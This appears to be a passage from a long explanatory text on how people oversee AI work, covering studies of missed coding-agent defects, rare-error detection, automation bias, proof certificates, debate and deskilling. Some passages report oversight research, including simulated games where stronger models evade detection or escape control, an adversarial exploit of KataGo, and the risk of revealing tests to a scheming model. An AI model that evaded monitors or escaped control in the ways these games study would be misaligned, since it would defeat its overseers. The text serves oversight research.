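These results show that teaching can change metacognition, but not that teaching creates it. Heyes and colleagues know of no study that compares how well people in different cultures can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, although their hypothesis predicts that cultures will differ. *Conversation and the evolution of metacognition* considers a combination of genes and cultural learning more likely than either alone. The evidence fits fairly well with the idea that a signal emerges early and people learn to interpret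 it.

Learned abilities probably contribute more to oversight than innate ones. A vague unease may make a programmer reread a function, but it takes explicit reasoning to realise that nobody has tested how it handles refunds. The experiments on ease of reading also suggest that an organisation could teach its overseers not to assume a smooth answer is true. No one has shown that this lesson would last through months of reading smooth answers that are mostly correct.

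### Programmers who missed silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied how people's doubts arise, or fail to, when an AI agent does the work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some had knowingly stopped checking work that did not matter much. Others realized only later that they had stopped checking, including one who said an invented citation "snapped me out of it".

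The main experiment had 36 participants, all with at least basic Python programming skills. Each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code with a visible failure for the third. The order varied between participants. Participants had to run automatic checks on the code and get a pass before handing it in. Code with a silent defect passed these checks, while code with a visible failure did not, and a comment pointed out the problem. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants could also read and edit the code, try it on their own examples, and question the agent.

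In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up members' charges, but it silently ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task might not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly lower after a miss than after a catch. Some defects were much harder to catch than others. Nine of 12 participants dealt with the missing refunds, but only one of 12 noticed that another program merged back-to-back classes into one.

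Most of the people who missed defects had done some checking. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the table shows how many tasks reached each stage.

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required checks | 33 | 32 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 15 | 20 |
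| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The most common failure came early, when participants did some checking but checked nothing relevant. In 23 tasks, they only reran an existing example, asked the agent to "check" the code, or did something similarly general. In five others, the participant produced evidence of the defect but did not see what it meant.

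The catch rate rose with programming skill, from 16.7% among the six beginners to 39.1% among the 23 intermediate programmers and 57.1% among the seven advanced ones. Participants rated their own skill, and the groups at either end were small, with the beginners catching two defects in 12 tasks and the advanced programmers eight in 14. Still, the trend fits the idea that choosing a revealing test takes trained expertise. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Frequent use of coding agents did not seem to teach people where the code would be wrong, whereas Russell and colleagues' frequent chatbot users had learned to recognise AI prose.

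Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. When they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Counting clicks or messages to the agent would therefore be a poor way for an employer to measure whether someone is checking. Eye-movement, heart and breathing measurements did not reliably indicate checking either.

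People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Of the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught, and one rated themselves less thorough. The ratings were useful for comparing a person with their own usual standard, but not for comparing people with each other. A team leader may therefore learn more by asking someone whether they checked more or less carefully than usual than by asking whether they are sure.

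### How long a warning lasts

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful with the agent's next piece of work. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for task difficulty, which suggests that a single success can be enough to put people at ease again.

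However, the group with a correct task in between had only six people. Their catch rate was also far below the usual level of about 39%. The simplest explanation, that a failure makes people briefly more alert and the effect then wears off, would only account for a return to that level. Chance, or something about those six people, probably explains part of the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

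The improvement between rounds may better show what makes people look harder. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the second round, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant, who had been sure of doing well, learned of a failure and concluded that there "might be a trap". About as many people did extra checking in the second round as in the first, but they recognised more defects. Practice could explain some of this, since everyone did the rounds in the same order.

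A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and another third failed visibly. A programmer working with a good agent may see far fewer faults, and has less reason to suspect hidden ones.

### Watching for a long time

People also find it hard to stay alert when very little happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps and report the occasional double step. They missed more of these after the first half hour. Many later experiments found the same decline in detection over time, known as the vigilance decrement. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes this decline as well documented and adds that detection worsens as the signal becomes rarer.

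The double step in Mackworth's test lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in screening, a mammogram stays in front of the radiologist until she decides to move on. The vigilance decrement is therefore most relevant to people who watch an AI agent act in real time and step in when something goes wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this being "on the loop", whereas a person "in the loop" approves each decision. It notes that people on the loop need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones. Someone who reads a finished report can go back over it, but rare errors are still easier to miss.

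### Why people miss rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to search for targets in artificial images of baggage. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose about fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Professionals are affected too. Wolfe and his colleagues mixed test mammograms into the normal workload of radiologists, who knew about the experiment but not which cases belonged to it. WBUR (2011) reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in these cases. They missed 12% when they read the same 100 cases, half of which had cancer, in one sitting. Wolfe warned against treating the 30% as a measure of the hospital's performance, because the researchers had chosen the cases for the study.

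When targets are rare, checkers could miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from everything else (lower sensitivity), or because they demand more evidence before reporting one (a higher criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a consistent finding that the criterion changes most and sensitivity changes little. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, for example, 141 people found 58% of the targets when half the displays had one, and gave false alarms on about 2% of the other displays. When a tenth of the displays had a target, they found 40% and gave false alarms on 0.4%. Sensitivity (d′) calculated from these averages barely changes, from 2.3 to 2.4, but the criterion rises from 0.93 to 1.45.

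A rising criterion isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that a share *p* of an AI system's reports is faulty, that each miss costs $C_M$, and that each false alarm costs $C_F$. Put zero on the scale of wrongness halfway between the centres for sound and faulty work. A faulty report is then $e^{d'x}$ times as likely as a sound one to leave an impression of strength *x*. A checker who wants to keep the total cost down should reject a report when accepting it has the higher expected cost:

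$$p\,e^{d'x}\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$$

Solving this for *x* gives the best criterion, and the share of faulty reports that fall below it is the miss rate:

$$c = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}\right), \qquad \text{miss rate} = \Phi\left(c-\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

The table shows results for an ideal checker with a d′ of 2 who treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad.

| Share of reports that are faulty | Best criterion (c) | Faulty reports missed | Sound reports rejected |
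|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 1.10 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.30 | 90% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 3.45 | 99% | almost none |

This checker tells faulty reports from sound ones equally well in every row, never gets tired, and makes the best possible use of the evidence. It still misses about 90% of the faults when 1% of the reports are faulty, because at that rate most suspicious-looking reports are sound. In 10,000 reports it would make about 95 wrong decisions, compared with 100 for someone who approved every report unread.

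This outcome depends on assuming that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, which is absurd for something like a lethal dose. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this exactly offsets the 99 sound reports for every faulty one. The best criterion returns to zero, and the checker again misses only 16% of the faults but also rejects 16% of the sound reports. In 10,000 reports, the checker catches 84 of the 100 faulty ones and rejects nearly 1,600 sound ones, so only about one rejection in 20 is correct. An organisation that wants its overseers to catch rare faults has to accept false alarms on this scale or find a way to raise d′.

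As AI becomes more reliable, the cost ratio has to rise to maintain the same criterion, from 9 when one in ten pieces of work is faulty to 999 when one in a thousand is. The relevant costs are those to the person checking. Gaube and colleagues list the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on how overseers interpret what they see. A reviewer whose manager complains about every delay, and who never hears about the faults that get through, may act as though false alarms were the worse mistake.

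People do not adjust as far as the ideal checker. When the share of displays containing a target falls from 50% to 10%, the best criterion for someone with a d′ of 2.3 rises by about 0.96, but the average in the study of 141 people rose by about half that. This partial adjustment helps explain why the radiologists missed 30% of rare cancers rather than 90%. They may also have cared more about missing a cancer than about raising a false alarm.

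### What changes the criterion

Telling people to be careful probably has little effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity. Caruso and colleagues review several methods that change how readily people report targets. In one, people do ordinary work without feedback, interrupted by short bursts of cases with many targets and feedback on each answer. They remain readier to report targets when they return to the ordinary cases. In a mammography task, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them so ready to report cancer that the usual effect of rarity reversed. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards for finding targets also reduce the effect.

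Accurate feedback after every case can make people more reluctant to report rare targets, because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers teaches them how rare the targets are. In experiments on identifying abnormal blood cells, this happened to both novices and experts when they received such feedback, but not when they received none. Kahneman and Klein's experts needed feedback to learn which cues to trust, so an organisation can't simply withhold it. One solution might be to train overseers on cases with many faults, so that feedback teaches the cues without suggesting that faults are rare.

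Another remedy is to plant known faults in ordinary work, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting such test cases did no better than having two people read each image. A second reader needs to be able to act alone, though. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that combining several people's judgements reduced most errors, but not misses when only 10% of the images contained the target. Most individuals missed the target in those cases, and a majority vote amplifies a mistake that most people make. If three independent checkers each miss 90% of faults, a majority vote misses about 97%, while letting any one of them reject the work reduces that to about 73%.

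A particular kind of error can be much rarer than errors in general. In a game that simulates airport screening, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these rare items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. An AI system that errs in one report out of 20 may make a specific error, such as confusing two patients, only once in several thousand reports. Overseers who are used to finding the system's ordinary errors may still miss that one.

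### Automation bias

People may follow a machine's answer instead of looking for evidence. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, dermatologists in a 2020 study became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

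In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. They also found that complacency, in which people monitor a reliable machine too little, appears mostly when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice does not remove it. Experts may be better at recognising an error they examine, but they can still fail to examine it.

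A field experiment with recruiters suggests that better AI can make people check its recommendations less carefully. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 résumés, and randomly varied whether they received AI recommendations and how good these were. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the résumés and were more likely to select whichever candidate it recommended. Their assessments were less accurate than those of recruiters with the worse AI. These effects came mainly from the more experienced recruiters, perhaps because relying on the AI left more of their skill unused.

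In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave an AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information. The same people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, so distrusting an AI's advice does not guarantee careful checking.

### The rising cost of inspection

A reviewer who almost never finds an error also has less reason to keep looking. As AI becomes more reliable, firms therefore have to pay more to keep people checking it carefully, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the human-AI contracting paradox. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says the price of motivating inspection "can get quite high, especially as AI gets even better".

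A simple example shows why. Suppose a firm pays a reviewer a fee for each report that is correct. Inspecting a report properly takes effort that the reviewer values at £5, and it catches 80% of faults. If 10% of the AI's reports are faulty, inspection raises the chance of earning the fee by 8 percentage points, so the fee must be at least £62.50 to justify the effort. If 1% are faulty, inspection raises the chance by only 0.8 points, so the fee must be at least £625. The firm has to pay this fee for nearly every report, because nearly every report is correct even without inspection.

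A bonus for each genuine fault caught would be cheaper. In the 1% case, a £625 bonus would cost the firm an average of only £5 per report. But the reviewer would inspect about 125 reports between payments, and someone else would have to confirm that each reported fault was real.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the paradox may lead firms to delay using better AI, to rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, or to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Bastani and Cachon see more promise in AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know where to look for errors. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that the best policy in their setting is to automate the cases where the AI is confident and give people the uncertain ones.

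Suppose that 1% of all reports are faulty, and that all the faulty ones are among the 10% the AI is least confident about. If someone checks only that 10%, then 10% of the reports they read are faulty. By the formula for the ideal checker, the share of faults missed falls from 90% to 54% if misses and false alarms are weighted equally. The reviewer also has a tenth as much to read. But nobody would check a faulty report that the AI was confident about.

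## Checking work in unfamiliar domains

An overseer may have no training in the field an AI is working in. Sometimes the work is so new that nobody has expert intuition about it, because that intuition requires seeing many examples and learning how they turned out. The overseer can still check some answers, because confirming an answer is often much easier than finding it.

### Answers that are easy to confirm

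Suppose you want to find two whole numbers, other than 1 and 8,633, whose product is 8,633. If you try the prime numbers in order, you will do 23 divisions before you reach 89, which goes in exactly 97 times. Confirming that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, and you don't have to know how anyone found the factors. Computer scientists call evidence like this a certificate. It comes with an answer and lets other people confirm it quickly.

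Some research mathematics works the same way. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. He had found the counterexample using the AI model Claude Fable. The conjecture is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one point into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, points that are close enough together always land in different places. The conjecture was that no two points anywhere would then land in the same place, so the map could be reversed.

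With *u* standing for 1 + *xy*, the map that refutes this is

$$F(x,y,z) = \big(u^3z + y^2u(3u+1),\;\; y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(3u+1),\;\; 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z\big)$$

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, which takes some algebra or a moment on a computer to confirm. The rest of the check needs only fractions. The point (0, 0, −1/4) lands on (−1/4, 0, 0). For the point (1, −3/2, 13/2), *u* is −1/2, and the three coordinates come to

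$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16} = -\tfrac14, \qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8} = 0, \qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2} = 0$$

The map therefore sends two different points to the same point, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, calls this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map is much harder, because the determinant of a map like this could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Tao thinks a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

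A reader with a certificate also doesn't have to decide whom to trust. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), John D. Cook describes asking Claude, a few days after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed, presumably because its training data predated the discovery. A reader who has the map can settle the disagreement by working out the fractions.

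### Checks that can only find faults

Most AI output comes without a proof of correctness that an overseer can check. The overseer can still look for contradictions, try test cases, or check other things that would have to be true if the answer were right. These checks can expose a wrong answer, but an answer that passes them may still be wrong.

An old trick for checking multiplication shows how a search for contradictions works. To check 89 × 97 = 8,633, the overseer adds up the digits of each number, repeating until one digit is left. This gives 8 for 89 and 7 for 97. The product of 8 and 7 is 56, which reduces to 2, and so does 8,633. If an AI had answered 8,643, the digits would have reduced to 3, and the overseer would know the answer was wrong without knowing the right one. But the wrong answer 8,363 would pass, because swapping two digits does not change their sum.

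Test cases can check a program without anyone reading it. A program that multiplies should return 97 for 1 × 97, and it should give the same result for 89 × 97 as for 97 × 89. If a program is wrong on a share *p* of possible inputs, the probability that *n* random tests all miss the fault is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a program fails on 1% of inputs, 299 random tests have a 95% chance of exposing the fault, but they will almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in a million. To find such a rare fault, the overseer has to choose inputs likely to cause trouble, such as the equal charge and refund that would have exposed one defect in the coding-agent experiment. The experienced programmers in that study fixed more of the hidden defects, so even a general method seems to work better for people who know the field.

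An overseer can test an explanation by checking what it predicts. The painkiller report concludes that light spoiled the vials near the window. If so, a vial wrapped in foil and left by the window should not spoil. If it does, heat is a more likely cause. If it doesn't, the result supports light, but only because heat would probably have spoiled the wrapped vial too. The overseer doesn't need to know pharmacology to do this, but does need to think of a comparison that separates the two explanations.

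### Elimination in infancy

Deciding between light and heat in this way involves elimination: either A or B; not A; therefore B. Logicians call this a disjunctive syllogism, and infants may be capable of it before they can talk. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed infants aged 12 and 19 months films of two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll. A screen hid both objects. A cup then scooped one up from behind the screen with only the object's top showing, so the infants could not tell which it was. When the screen dropped, it revealed the umbrella, so the cup had to hold the doll.

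In half the films the cup held an umbrella instead. The older infants looked at this for 10.5 seconds on average, compared with 7.7 seconds when they saw the doll. The younger ones looked for 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. The infants might have been reacting only to seeing the same object twice in a row, so the researchers made other films in which the logical outcome showed one object twice and the illogical outcome showed two different ones. Infants of both ages still looked longer at the illogical outcome. Their pupils also widened more when elimination became possible than in films where they had already seen which object went into the cup.

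Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues acknowledge that the infants might have guessed the more likely object first and switched when that guess failed, without drawing a logical inference. They argue that this explanation needs more assumptions than theirs. Even if they are right, reasoning by elimination emerges early but is not clearly innate.

Toddlers use elimination for more than finding hidden objects. In *A Continuity in Logical Development*, Cesana-Arlotti and Halberda (2024) gave each of 36 toddlers, mostly aged two, one of three tasks: learning a word, learning what an animal likes, or finding the winner of a race. In the word task, a toddler might see a ball and a strange object and hear "Point at the dax!" Toddlers who were already looking at the strange object tended to glance at the ball and back before pointing, as if ruling out the ball, although they could have succeeded by matching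 the new word to the new thing. The pattern was similar in the other tasks. According to *Higher-Order Logical Reasoning in Preschool Children*, great apes, baboons and grey parrots also show evidence of simple logical inference, but researchers do not yet know when children acquire more complex logic.

Elimination works only if the list of possibilities is complete. An overseer with spoiled vials has to think of light, heat, a bad batch and a faulty freezer. The films gave the infants two possibilities, so the experiments did not test whether infants could come up with the possibilities themselves. Formal logic, algebra and controlled experiments also go well beyond what infants do, and people usually learn them through instruction. Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues describe a large gulf between infants' thinking and adults' explicit reasoning.

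### Believable conclusions

Many adults have trouble judging an argument separately from its conclusion. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked students to assume that certain statements were true and decide whether a conclusion followed from them. For example, suppose that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, which is hard to believe. It does not follow that some addictive things are not cigarettes, although most people know this is true. Under those two assumptions, expensive cigarettes could be the only addictive things.

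The table shows the share of students who accepted each kind of conclusion.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92% | 46% | 92% | 8% |
| 2 (64 students) | 86% | 62% | 66% | 13% |
| 3 (32 students) | 91% | 53% | 67% | 6% |

Psychologists call this belief bias. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they followed logically. The instructions in the third experiment put more stress on accepting only valid conclusions, but students still accepted two thirds of the invalid, believable ones.

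A conclusion's believability seems to affect both sensitivity (d′) and criterion. If rejecting an invalid argument counts as a hit, the averages from the second experiment give a d′ of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones. The criterion moves from 0.75, which favours acceptance, to −0.41, which favours rejection.

The students' explanations suggest that considering both starting statements is a partial remedy. In the second experiment, 48 students explained their reasoning aloud. When they judged the valid but unbelievable argument, 25 of them mentioned both statements, and 24 of these correctly accepted the conclusion, compared with only 5 of the other 23. Some students may have made up their explanations after deciding. Mentioning both statements did not seem to help with the invalid but believable argument, which 13 of the 17 students who did so still accepted.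 To see what is wrong with that argument, a reader has to look for a case in which the statements are true and the conclusion is false, such as a world where only expensive cigarettes are addictive.

*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* describes two main explanations of belief bias. One is that people examine an argument's logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable, and the other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* objects to treating logic and belief as opposites, since theories of reasoning based on probability can include both. Outside a logic test, it is often sensible to suspect an argument for something you know to be false.

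But this suspicion depends on knowing something about the subject. If people examine the logic only when a conclusion seems wrong, an overseer in an unfamiliar field will rarely have a reason to do so. No experiment has tested this on people who oversee AI.

### What a proof checker settles

A proof checker tests an argument regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. In programs such as Lean and Isabelle, an author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used Isabelle to verify Alpöge's map almost immediately, and Lean versions appeared on the day of the announcement.

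Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what people think it means. Suppose an AI has to prove that a payment program never lets an account balance fall below zero, and it describes the balance using Lean's natural numbers. These include no negative numbers, and Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. The proof would be correct and Lean would accept it, but the real account could still be overdrawn. To notice this, a reviewer has to know how Lean treats subtraction. But the statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so people have less to read.

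A proof checker also cannot show whether a result is new. Korbonits (2026), in *The Verification Problem*, recounts OpenAI's claim in October 2025 that its model had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that tracks Erdős's problems, publicly pointed out that the model had found solutions already in the literature. Lean could have confirmed every proof without revealing the mistake.

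In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. This time nine mathematicians, including Bloom, reviewed the proof and wrote a companion paper. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that 16 mathematicians later published the Leiden Declaration. In it, they ask researchers to disclose their use of AI and credit earlier work, and warn against announcing results before other mathematicians can evaluate them.

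People may also want to understand why a result is true. After the Jacobian counterexample was discovered, mathematicians worked out a geometric explanation of it, and Tao rewrote it to rely on fewer apparent miracles, though he still has no fully satisfactory explanation for one that remains. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions, and checking the fractions for the three-dimensional map gives little idea of what to expect there.

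### Splitting a task into parts

Overseers often face questions that no one can state formally, such as whether a set of experiments shows that a drug is safe. They can make these questions more manageable by splitting them into parts and checking each part separately. For the painkiller report, one person could check the sums, another could look up the citations, and a third could review the dose.

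However, this could miss the error in the conclusion about the window. Every observation in that passage is true, so someone who checks them one by one will approve them all. The error is that the report never compares the vials that spoiled with those that did not, and a reader notices this only by considering the observations together.

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that splitting a task can also leave parts that are hard to judge. They call a task crisp if people can verify success and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it has no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy for people to check, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The difficult ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

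Bowkis and colleagues' main example is a plan to have AI agents do much of the research needed to decide whether the next AI system is safe to use. Part of that decision might be judging how much researchers can learn about the new system from an experiment on a different model that was built to misbehave. Experts could easily disagree about this, but existing methods for splitting up tasks assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part. Bowkis and colleagues accept that splitting still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they regard how often this is true of safety research as an open question.

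Putting the answers back together is hard too. Suppose that ten studies all suggest that a system is safe, and that each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. But if they all depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 5%. Someone who checks the studies one at a time may never notice the shared assumption. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model have the same training and may make the same mistakes.

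They also expect AI agents doing research to make errors that human reviewers would not think to check for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer could fix this in seconds but might never look at the file name. Training on human approval could make the problem worse by leaving mainly the errors that reviewers miss.

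In many fields, later experiments would expose a mistaken conclusion, as they eventually did when nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible ether. Bowkis and colleagues, who offer an argument rather than a measurement, worry that a wrong verdict on a dangerous AI system could do catastrophic harm before anyone discovered the mistake.

### Letting AI systems argue

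An overseer who cannot judge an answer alone can get help from another AI. In an early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who worked with an unreliable chatbot did better than either the chatbot or people working alone. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues had proposed a more structured method called debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

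*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of this on 507 people, using scientific topics few of them were likely to know. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three short turns each. About half the people started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single AI adviser that might be defending either answer, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

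These results are modest. Guessing would give 50%, and the percentages correspond to a debate group of 92 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The debate group also started lower, so it had more room to improve. The experiment is better evidence that debate can correct some mistaken beliefs than that it leads to reliable verdicts. Combining people's separate verdicts by vote gave 62.5%, and discussing the debate as a group added nothing. When less capable AI models judged the debates, debate helped some of them, made little difference to others and made one small model much worse.

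A debater's style can also influence the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) gave one side in debates about detective stories advantages such as more jargon or longer speeches. Verdicts moved towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not it was right.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that a critic is useful when it is better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The study paired strong AI models with weaker AI judges on programming and logic problems. In three of five pairings, adding a critic cut the judges' acceptance of wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges in those pairings also did less of their own checking when they had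 a critic, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit of a full debate.

If people respond in the same way, an overseer should ask a critic for something to test. For example, if the critic says "this program fails when the list is empty," the overseer can run the program on an empty list. A judge can also require the AI that gives the answer to prove it. The AI judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) had instructions to reject any mathematical solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, partly because the solver might cite results that do not exist.

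Debate may not be the best format for every judge. According to *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did 6.3% better on average when two AI advisers worked through their disagreement together than when the advisers debated, but stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

### When the system is much stronger

As AI systems improve, the gap between them and their overseers may grow. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how this gap affects oversight by having AI models play games in which one side tries to escape detection and the other tries to catch it. They rated the models on the Elo scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should win about 10 games out of 11.

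Engels and colleagues also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of five stages succeeds 90% of the time, the whole process succeeds only 59% of the time. They estimated the overseer's chance of success against a system 400 points stronger, using the best number of stages for each game.

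| Game | Overseer's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the hidden killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

The debate figure looks much better than the others, but a judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time. The overseers in these estimates were also language models available by early 2025, not humans. People might have done better at finding the flaws in programs, since Engels and colleagues say those flaws were often obvious to humans.

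A rating summarises results over many games, so a system can be far stronger than people overall and still have a weakness they can see. For example, the program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human. A group of stones in Go is captured when no empty points are left next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a computer opponent that played poor moves from the start but set a trap involving stones arranged in a loop. KataGo repeatedly failed to defend its stones and lost a large group that a human could easily have saved.

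David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs like it struggle to judge groups of stones that form a loop, because such groups are normally very rare. A person can follow the stones around the loop and count the empty points beside them, even without having seen that arrangement before. This takes some knowledge of Go, and the person who analysed the games was an expert-level player. But watching KataGo's ordinary games would probably not have revealed the weakness. Researchers exposed it by training another program to beat KataGo, and a human player could then see KataGo's mistake.

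## What reliance on AI does to the ability to catch errors

People who supervise a capable machine need skills that they rarely get to practise. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay mainly about people who run automated industrial plants. Engineers automate a process because they expect a machine to control it better than a person, and then they ask a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But manual skills decline without use, and people recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, so a former expert may perform like a beginner when taking over. Failures also tend to be unusual, so handling them takes more skill than ordinary operation. Bainbridge added that the first operators of automated plants still had skills they had learned under manual control, which later generations would lack. She concluded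 that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in.

Reliance on AI can let an error through in three ways. Suppose a pharmacologist approves the lethal dose in the painkiller report. If she would have rejected it when working alone, she deferred to the machine, which is called automation bias. If she would have rejected it five years ago but wouldn't now, even alone, she has lost the skill, which is called deskilling. If she trained with an assistant that always worked out doses for her, she may never have had the skill. Natali, Marconi and colleagues call this upskilling inhibition in *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*. Testing her without AI can show whether she deferred or lacks the skill, but only an earlier test can show whether she ever had it.

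Until recently, hardly anyone had run such tests on doctors who use AI. Natali and colleagues systematically reviewed 22 papers on deskilling in medicine, all of them interviews, reviews, essays or opinion pieces.

### Colonoscopies before and after AI

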